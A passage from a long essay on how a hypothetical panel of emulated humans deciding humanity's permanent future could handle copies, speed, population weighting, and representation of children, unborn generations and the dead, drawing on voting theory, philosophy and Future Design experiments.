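A ban would also rule out some useful practices, such as running the same panel twice to see whether it reaches the same conclusions. Copies could also arise by accident. Organisers might restore a member from a backup after it seemed lost in a hardware failure, then find that the first version is still running. Neither version would have done anything wrong, but deleting either might be killing someone. A participant in *Ideas wanted* proposes deterring deliberate copying by transferring the offender's property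 and rights to the illegal copy. That might deter someone who cared about keeping their own position, but a fanatic might gladly hand everything to a being with the same beliefs.

The best rule for the panel is probably to give each original one vote, which can be divided among its copies. Members could not gain votes by copying themselves, but copies that disagree could still vote differently. Organisers would still need to guard against forced copying, and a court outside the panel could cancel any division of a vote that a member had not freely chosen.

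### When two copies become two people

If a member makes a copy and the two work in separate groups for 300 subjective years, they may end up with different friends, opinions and even native languages. Each could then reasonably object to having half a vote.

*Friendly thoughts on thoughtful friendliness* (2023) imagines a machine that makes a perfect replica of a man called Bob. Both versions are equally convinced that they are the Bob who entered the machine. The paper takes the straightforward description to be that there was one person before the replication and there are two afterwards, but it also considers the alternative that there is still one Bob, with two bodies.

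Bostrom and Shulman hold that running the same program twice produces twice as much conscious experience. If so, two copies can suffer twice as much as one from the first second, even if they are identical. Bostrom and Shulman also note that related copies may have more in common than a person has with their much younger or older self, so the copies might share some rights and responsibilities. The opinion of a copy made an hour ago adds almost nothing to what the panel already knew, even though the copy is a separate being that can be hurt.

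Two copies of the same person would have less in common after 300 years. If the original was 40 when scanned and the copies split soon afterwards, the years they shared would make up only about 12 per cent of each copy's life. Organisers could compare how often the two copies agreed with how often unrelated members did. If there was no difference, they could treat the copies' judgements as separate evidence. They might still find a difference, since both copies would have the same temperament and childhood.

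Even if two copies of an emulation had become two different people, they would not represent two shares of humanity. Their original received one of the panel's 200 places because it represented about 41 million people, and copying the emulation added no constituents. A panel whose authority came from resembling humanity would have no reason to give the copies a second vote. A society in which emulations were citizens might have one, because its members would vote on their own behalf as well as on behalf of others.

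Waiting periods would do little to stop a lineage from gaining votes in that society. In *Ideas wanted*, one participant suggests that copies should get the vote after some time, much as children wait 18 years. At 1,000 times biological speed, 18 subjective years pass in less than a week, and 300 pass in under four months. Another participant objects that people could design copies not to diverge, and that such a rule would favour people who did so.

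### Equal votes, unequal influence

Even if each lineage had one vote, copies could dominate the discussion. If one member ran 10,000 copies, the other 199 ran one each, and every copy had the same right to speak, 98 per cent of the speakers would come from that member's lineage.

A much smaller advantage could decide the outcome over centuries. In the earlier model of drift, a view that starts with one member of 200 has a 0.5 per cent chance of becoming universal. If that member has 20 copies in the discussion, they make up 20 of the 219 voices, and the chance rises to about 9 per cent. The lineage would still have only one vote, but everyone else might have adopted its view by the time the panel voted.

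Speed gives a similar advantage. A member who ran ten times as fast as the others could read ten times as much and prepare ten replies to an opponent's one. One participant in *Ideas wanted* asks whether such an emulation should have ten times the voting power, since a four-year term of government would last 40 years for it. Another replies that if people could buy speed, extra votes for speed would give more power to the rich. According to MIT IDE's *Q&A With Robin Hanson* (2016), Hanson expects emulations to run at a wide range of speeds, typically 1,000 times human speed.

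Shulman and Bostrom cite Hanson's estimate that, up to a point, doubling an emulation's speed would roughly double the cost of its hardware. Ten copies would then cost about as much as one emulation running ten times as fast, so a member who wasn't allowed to make copies could buy speed instead. Organisers could give each lineage equal computing power and let it choose between more copies and more speed. A lineage that chose ten copies would run each at a tenth of the speed of a single emulation. The copies could still attend ten meetings at once, so organisers should also limit speaking time by lineage.

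Copies would have other advantages that are harder to limit. According to *3. Uploading*, sufficiently similar copies could merge, and emulations could exchange information much faster than people can talk. Twenty copies might attend 20 different meetings, combine what they had learned and agree on a strategy before unrelated members had finished briefing each other.

A lineage also has the blind spots of its original. Suppose each member has a 10 per cent chance of noticing a fatal flaw in a plan. There is an 88 per cent chance that at least one of 20 independent members will notice it, but if 20 copies think identically, their chance remains 10 per cent. Copies with different experience would do better, though they might all miss a flaw that their original was brought up to ignore.

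The same similarity makes a lineage easy to manipulate. Bostrom and Shulman warn that someone with an exact copy could experiment on it to find psychological weaknesses, perfect an attack and then use that attack on the whole lineage. If one member had 20 copies on the panel, an attacker who had stolen a backup could test arguments and threats on it in private until they found one that would work on all 20.

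### Weighting members by population

Organisers might want members who stand for more people to count for more. Plurality gives the European Union as an example of a body that weights votes by population. On the panel, a member who stood for 8 million people could have less weight than one who stood for 80 million.

However, giving a member more weight has the same effect on a vote as adding copies that always agree with it. A member with 20 votes is mathematically identical to a bloc of 20 copies. Survey statisticians measure the cost with another version of effective sample size:

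effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² ÷ (sum of the squared weights)

The effective number of independent voters is the square of the total number of votes divided by the sum of the squares of each person's votes. If 200 people have one vote each, this is 200. If one person's copies have 20 votes and 180 other people have one each, it is 200² ÷ (20² + 180), or about 69. Giving one person's copies a tenth of the votes would therefore make the panel's vote about as reliable a guide to public opinion as a vote of 69 independent people.

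Some weighting is still worth the loss of precision. Suppose 100 small peoples each make up 0.1 per cent of humanity and each have one member on the panel, while the other 100 members represent the remaining 90 per cent. If 80 per cent of people in the small groups support a proposal and 40 per cent of everyone else does, support in humanity as a whole is 44 per cent, but on an unweighted panel it would average 60 per cent. Weighting each member by the population they represent would remove this 16-point bias. It would reduce the effective sample size from 200 to about 122, but the margin of error on an even split would rise by only 2 points, from 6.9 to 8.9.

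Larger differences in weight do much more damage. If each of the UN's 193 member states sent one person, with votes weighted by population, the panel would have an effective sample size of only about 14. The members from India and China would together hold about 35 per cent of the votes. When they agreed, they would win more than 99.9 per cent of contests in which every other member was equally likely to vote either way. Yet no two people could reflect the range of opinion among the nearly three billion they would represent.

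Weights can also give a misleading picture of power. Banzhaf's best-known example was the county board of Nassau, New York, where six members had 9, 9, 7, 3, 1 and 1 votes and a majority needed 16. Any two of the three largest members could pass a proposal together, but one of them couldn't pass it even with the support of all three smallest members. The three smallest members therefore had no power, despite holding five votes between them.

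Penrose proposed giving countries votes in proportion to the square root of their populations. India would have fewer than 400 times as many votes as Tuvalu, instead of about 140,000 times as many. He reasoned that a citizen of a large country is less likely to decide how it votes, and that square-root weights compensate for this if delegates follow national majorities. Panel members would follow their own judgement, so nobody outside the panel could decide how they voted. The rule would still reduce the largest weights, but Penrose's argument for it would not apply.

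If organisers can afford more scans, they should give large populations more members instead of heavier votes. India's share of a 200-seat panel would be about 35 seats. Thirty-five different Indians could disagree about religion, caste and economic policy, and each would have one vote. Organisers could save money by scanning one person and making 34 copies, but if the copies kept agreeing, the effect would be the same as giving that person 35 votes.

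## Children, future generations and the dead

If India had 35 members on the panel, all of them would probably be adults, although nearly a third of Indians are under 18. Allocating seats by population also leaves out the dead and people who don't exist yet. A permanent decision could matter to all these groups, so organisers need a way to decide who has a claim to be represented.

### Who has a claim

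According to the all-affected principle, everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. In their introduction to a volume on the principle, Archon Fung and Sean Gray contrast it with theories that start from a fixed set of citizens in a fixed territory. The principle suits a world panel better than those theories do, because the panel's decisions would affect people everywhere.

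The principle is hard to apply because who is affected depends on what is decided. Suppose the panel considers covering part of the Sahara with solar farms to power emulations. The people who live there would lose their land if the plan passed, but might notice nothing if it failed. Read literally, the principle would give them a vote only if the plan passed, which nobody can know beforehand. The political theorist Robert Goodin, in *Enfranchising all affected interests, and its alternatives* (2007), concludes that the principle must cover everyone whom any possible decision on any possible agenda might affect. That means almost everybody, including people in the future.

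Designers of AI have faced the same question. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Eliezer Yudkowsky, 2004) proposes the plan that the villain with a trillion copies tried to exploit. If someone asks for box A because she thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B, then in a sense she wants box B. The AI would similarly look for what humanity would want if people knew more, thought for longer, were more like the people they wished they were and had "grown up farther together". It would act only where these improved wishes agreed.

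Yudkowsky starts with the billions of people alive when the AI begins, and lets their improved wishes decide whether to admit others, such as chimpanzees. He considers giving every individual their own wish instead, but objects that a six-month-old baby has no wish to become an adult human. That idea comes from its genes and parents, so an AI that developed only what was already in the baby's mind might turn it into something very strange. Yudkowsky suggests that humanity might require a six-year-old to grow into an 18-year-old before deciding what to become next.

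In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom discusses embryos, people with severe dementia, the dead, future people, animals and digital minds. He describes the option of starting with all living adults and letting them decide whether to include anyone else. The adults may still care about the welfare of those left out at the start, though they might put their own interests first.

Both writers therefore leave the boundary to the people already inside it. Yudkowsky recognises that this is risky, because if 80 per cent of humanity turned out to be selfish even on reflection, they might vote to exclude the other 20 per cent. The risk would be greater with a panel, because 200 people would be drawing the boundary instead of billions.

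### Children

About 2.4 billion people are under 18, and their share of 200 seats would be about 59. If scanning were fatal, no parent could properly agree to it for a healthy child. A harmless scan is harder to rule out, because parents already enroll children in low-risk medical research. But the emulated child would then face 1,000 subjective years of work that she was never old enough to accept.

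She would also soon stop being a child. At 1,000 times biological speed, a ten-year-old would turn 18 in less than three days, and a newborn would do so within a week. For the rest of the calendar year she would be an adult who remembered childhood, like everyone else on the panel. Those memories would be unusual, since she would have spent her adolescence among the other members.

Organisers could run her at ordinary speed, but she would be far too slow to join the discussion. They could keep restoring her to the day of the scan, which would erase everything she had learned and keep her from growing up. Or they could replace her with another child every two subjective years, before she turned 12. Filling 59 seats this way for 1,000 subjective years would take 29,500 children. It would be much simpler to leave children unscanned and occasionally pause the panel to question a few hundred of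 them.

Parents could also vote on their children's behalf, which is called Demeny voting after the demographer Paul Demeny. In *Give Parents the Vote*, Kleinfeld and Sachs (2025) defend a version of it for American elections, arguing that parents already look after children's interests everywhere else. The legal scholar Joseph Fishkin (2025) accepts several of their premises but thinks they misunderstand what voting is for.

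Stephanopoulos (2025), in *Give Young Adults the Vote*, raises the more practical problem that American parents are on average more conservative than their children, so their extra votes would often go against what the children wanted. Being older, parents are also less willing to make sacrifices now for benefits much later. Stephanopoulos would give young adults extra votes instead. Kleinfeld and Sachs (2025), in their reply *What Is Voting For?*, describe this as a way of estimating children's future preferences.

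The only precedents for giving parents extra votes seem to be Tunisia and Morocco under French rule between the world wars, where fathers of four or more children had a second vote. *Does Voting Solve the Intergenerational Sustainability Dilemma?* (Katsuki and Hizen, 2020) mentions these cases and a survey of Japanese voters in which 68 per cent of parents with children under the voting age supported extra votes for parents, compared with 32 per cent of parents with older children and 45 per cent of adults without children. The paper also describes an online experiment in which parents voted on how much of their money to give to organisations that help future generations. Mothers of children under the voting age voted to give more than other parents when everyone had one vote, but this difference disappeared when they had a second vote to cast for their children.

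Proxy votes for children would suit a referendum on the panel's conclusions better than the panel itself. In a worldwide referendum, proxies for children could make up 29 per cent of the votes, and the parents casting them would see their children every day. A mother on the panel, however, might spend 1,000 subjective years away from her daughter. If the girl was six on the day of the scan, she would be only seven when the panel finished.

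Some adults can't consent either. Kleinfeld and Sachs would let court-appointed guardians vote for people who lack the mental capacity to vote themselves. About 57 million people have dementia, which would entitle them to between one and two seats. Someone in the early stages could agree to a scan while she still understood it, but an emulation that stayed at that stage would know little about the later ones. Many people with intellectual disabilities can make their own decisions with support, so organisers should offer that support before turning to a guardian.

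### People who don't exist yet

About 130 million babies will be born during the panel's calendar year, and a proportional allocation would give them about three seats. The panel can harm or help them as it can people already alive, because most of their mothers will be pregnant before it decides anything. But its decision would influence which people are born much later.

Major policies affect who will be born, as the philosopher Derek Parfit argued in a passage quoted in Tännsjö's *Future People, the All Affected Principle*. They change whom people marry and when they conceive, and a child conceived a month later would be a different child. Parfit thought that after three centuries, nobody in a community would have been born if it had chosen a different policy. This creates the non-identity problem. If a policy leaves people with poor but worthwhile lives, it is hard to say that it harmed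 them, because without it they would never have lived.

Tännsjö defends the all-affected principle, which requires everyone affected by a decision to take part in it, against the objection that this is impossible because future people can't take part. He argues that if future people owe their existence to our decisions, we don't affect them in the ordinary sense, so the principle doesn't require us to include them. He applies this even to careless disposal of nuclear waste, which he thinks would be wrong, but not because it wronged anyone in particular. On his view, people alive now should try to reach the morally correct decision about the future, and don't need to represent anybody's interests.

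Many people will think that a decision affects whoever has to live with it, however they came to exist. Tännsjö considers the consequences of a looser definition like this. Suppose policy A would produce ten billion very happy people, and policy B would produce eleven billion different people whose lives were barely worth living. If only the people who will actually exist have representatives, those representatives will approve of whichever policy is chosen. If all the possible people have representatives with equal votes, policy B wins by eleven billion votes to ten billion.

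Votes could instead be weighted by how much each person would gain by existing. If a very happy life is worth 100 units and a life barely worth living is worth one, the ten billion would win easily. But they would lose to a little over a trillion people with lives barely worth living. Parfit called a result of this kind the repugnant conclusion. Tännsjö accepts it, but most people don't. Organisers who adopted this voting rule would have taken a side on population ethics before the panel met.

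The panel could also influence what future people value. It might recommend a civilisation of emulations descended from contented, obedient originals, and these emulations might well approve of the decision. Their approval would be little evidence that the decision was right, because the people who would have objected would never have existed. So the panel couldn't justify a permanent plan by predicting that future people would be grateful for it.

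Some philosophers have proposed reserving seats in legislatures for representatives of future generations. Tännsjö names Gregory Kavka, Virginia Warren and Andrew Dobson, and objects that people who don't exist can't hold their representatives to account. On an emulated panel this objection would apply to every member, since the living couldn't remove anyone either.

The Swedish political theorist Ludvig Beckman argues instead that future people aren't subject to today's laws in the way that gives citizens a right to vote, because they will be able to change those laws once they are alive. This is a good argument against giving the unborn seats in an ordinary parliament. It fails for a panel whose decision nobody could repeal, because future people would be subject to that decision without ever having had a chance to vote on it.

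### Speaking for the unborn in practice

Even if future people have a claim, a proxy might not help them. The Japanese economist Tatsuyoshi Saijo and his colleagues have tested this in a research programme called Future Design, in which some participants speak for people who will live later.

*Negotiating with the future* (Kamijo, Komiya and colleagues, 2016) reports the first experiment, in which 180 students decided in groups of three. Five groups followed one another in a chain, like generations. The first group had ten minutes to choose between option A, which paid it 3,600 yen, and option B, which paid 2,700. If a group chose A, both options paid the next group 900 yen less, and if it chose B, the amounts stayed the same.

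In seven of the twelve chains, one member of each group was told to negotiate on behalf of the later groups. This spokesperson's pay still depended on what their own group chose. Of the 35 groups with a spokesperson, 21 (60 per cent) chose B, compared with 7 of the 25 groups (28 per cent) in the other chains. The spokespeople also seem to have influenced their partners. Among the partners whose final opinion was clear, 54 per cent favoured B, compared with 28 per cent of students in groups without a spokesperson.

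The spokespeople made the most difference in groups where at least one member was not "prosocial", meaning inclined to share fairly with others. These groups chose B in 13 of 21 cases with a spokesperson and in none of nine without one. Groups whose three members were all prosocial chose B in 8 of 14 cases with a spokesperson and in 7 of 16 without one, a difference too small to show any effect.

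These results are encouraging but limited. Later groups could see what earlier groups in their chain had chosen, so the 60 decisions were not independent. Kamijo and colleagues add that Japanese students may have felt pressure to do what their professors seemed to want, and that participants could see members of later groups in the waiting room. The spokesperson also made up a third of the group, equivalent to about 67 members of a panel of 200. Above all, participants knew that later groups would want more money, but nobody knows what people will want in 10,000 years.

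Extra votes without discussion had a much smaller effect. Katsuki and Hizen had 144 students vote separately in a similar game, then used their votes to simulate millions of chains of six groups. Groups chose the sustainable option 9 per cent of the time when everyone had one vote, 15 per cent when one member had a second vote to cast for later groups, and 17 per cent when all three did. The comparison with the first experiment is rough because the rules and the method of calculating results differed, but a spokesperson may still achieve more by speaking than by voting.

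An extra vote can also annoy the people who don't get one. In *Voting on Behalf of a Future Generation* (2019), participants with one vote were less likely to choose the option that was fair to a future generation if someone else had two votes for no stated reason. This effect disappeared when the researchers explained that the second vote was for the future generation.

Later studies have had mixed results. In *The impact of imaginary future generations on the preference for carbon tax schemes*, Kuo, Wu and colleagues (2026) report an online survey in Taiwan with 950 valid responses. They asked half the respondents to imagine being part of a future generation, which raised the probability of choosing a carbon tax by 11 per cent. But they also cite a study in Bangladesh, where a similar exercise worked in the countryside but had little effect in cities, and another study in which such an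 exercise didn't make people more willing to donate to environmental groups.

Spokespeople may also favour some future people over others. In two studies with more than 3,000 participants in total, *Ingroup favoritism and outgroup derogation in intergenerational cooperation* found that people made more sustainable choices when members of their own group would benefit later, and more selfish ones when outsiders would. The second study defined the groups by nationality, Japanese and Chinese. A panel member speaking for "the unborn" might therefore think mostly of their own country's descendants.

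The Japanese town of Yahaba has gone furthest in applying the method of having residents speak for future generations outside the laboratory. RIETI, a Japanese economic research institute, describes an exercise with four groups of five or six residents, two of which spoke as "the people of 2060". Their plans for the town differed clearly from those of the other two groups. According to Osaka University, the town held exercises in 2015 and 2017 and used the method for its main administrative plan in 2019. It has had a Future Strategy Section since 2023, according to KAKEN, a Japanese database of research grants. It is too early to know whether people in 2060 will approve of what the town has done.

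Wales has had a Future Generations Commissioner since 2016. The commissioner can review what public bodies do and make recommendations that they must answer publicly, but cannot block their decisions. In 2019 the Welsh government cancelled a £1.4 billion motorway that the commissioner had opposed. The first minister gave cost and environmental damage as his reasons, so it is unclear how much the commissioner's opposition mattered. Such an office can make a government explain its decisions, but this would be less useful if a decision were permanent and the explanation came afterwards.

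### The dead

In *Reflections on the Revolution in France* (1790), Burke described society as a partnership between the living, the dead and those not yet born. On this view, the living look after what their ancestors built and may not dispose of it as they please. Thomas Paine replied in *Rights of Man* that no generation has the right to govern after it has died.

The dead can have a claim only if what happens now can be good or bad for them. Heathwood (2025) suspects in *Posthumous Harm* that most people would deny that it can. But many of the same people would feel that breaking a deathbed promise to a friend wronged her. One explanation is that a person can want things to happen after her death, such as the survival of her language, and that these wishes can go unfulfilled even though she will never know.

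In *Dead People and the All‐Affected Principle*, Bengtson (2020) argues that the principle requires us to include the dead, because they can be harmed and decisions can affect them legally. For example, a change in inheritance law can defeat the purpose of a will. Someone who finds votes for the dead absurd could treat this as a reason to give up the principle.

Paine's position also causes a problem for the panel. If the dead have no claim on the living, the wishes of people alive today will have no claim on later generations once everyone alive today has died. A permanent decision would impose those wishes for as long as civilisation lasted. Its defenders would have to explain why future people should be bound by our wishes when we aren't bound by our ancestors'.

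Even if the dead have a claim, nobody can ask them what they want, and their recorded wishes depended on what they knew. Yudkowsky imagines an American from 1800 seeing the country in 2000. Some abolitionists would be glad that slavery had ended, but he thinks most would recoil from interracial marriage. A panel could follow the recorded wishes of the dead and inherit their prejudices, or try to correct those wishes, mostly by guessing.

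Preserved brains would hardly help represent the dead. Around 109 billion people have died, and only about 400 of them are in cryonic storage, or roughly one in 270 million. Those 400 all died in the past 60 years or so, and nearly all lived in rich countries, whereas most of the dead were farmers or foragers, and a very large share died as children. An emulation of one of the 400 could speak for herself but would know little more than anyone else about what a medieval peasant wanted.

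Living people who feel bound by their ancestors would probably be better advocates for the dead. They could tell the panel which graves, languages, promises and unfinished work the dead cared about. The panel could protect many of these with little sacrifice, without giving the dead a say in everything else.

### Seats, duties, vetoes and waiting

Reserved seats would ensure that somebody on the panel had the job of raising these groups' interests. The Future Design experiments suggest that this can change what the other members think. But there is no principled way to choose the number of seats. If a trillion people will live in the future and seats are allocated by population, everyone alive today would share fewer than two of the 200. Organisers would have to choose a smaller number for the unborn, such as 20. If those 20 members always voted together, they would have as much power as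 a bloc of 20 copies, which is a lot for people who are guessing what their constituents want.

A duty on every member would avoid the problem of numbers, and nobody could treat the unborn as a colleague's responsibility. The duty might work better if it required members to do something specific. *Intergenerational sustainability is enhanced by taking the perspective of future generations* (Shahen, Kotani and Saijo, 2021) describes a single-player game in which each person first imagined being next in line and said what they wanted from the person before them, then returned to their own position and chose. Kuo and colleagues report that this made players 15.8 per cent more likely to choose the sustainable option. Panel members could do the same before each important vote, taking the part of a child or of someone born 500 years from now. An outside court could check that they had done it,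 but not whether they were sincere.

A veto would give absent groups more protection than a duty, because guardians could stop an irreversible plan even if most members supported it. Yudkowsky at first proposed a similar rule, under which the AI would need much less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Later in the same essay he moved this rule out of the AI's starting design, partly because it might make mistakes in that design too hard to correct. He still allowed the designers, or a judge they appointed, to stop the AI before its decisions became irrevocable, but not to steer it.

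The number of guardians who must object to block a plan matters a lot. Suppose there are ten, and each independently objects to 60 per cent of bad plans and 5 per cent of good ones. If any one of them could block a plan, they would stop nearly all the bad plans but also 40 per cent of the good ones. If three had to object, they would stop about 99 per cent of the bad plans and only 1 per cent of the good ones. Real guardians would do worse because they would share some blind spots. A veto also can't help when doing nothing has irreversible results, as when a species or a language is dying out.

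The panel could also decide less, settling only what can't wait and letting its other decisions expire after 30 years unless the people then alive renewed them. Of the four devices, only this one would let children and future people decide for themselves. It would restore most of Beckman's argument, since later generations could change what they inherited. It would do nothing for the dead, and it would work only if no government or company took an irreversible step in the meantime.

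If humanity put off its permanent decisions for 18 years, everyone who is now a child would be old enough to vote on them, and nobody would have to guess what they wanted. But more than a billion people would die in those years, including many who would have wanted a say.
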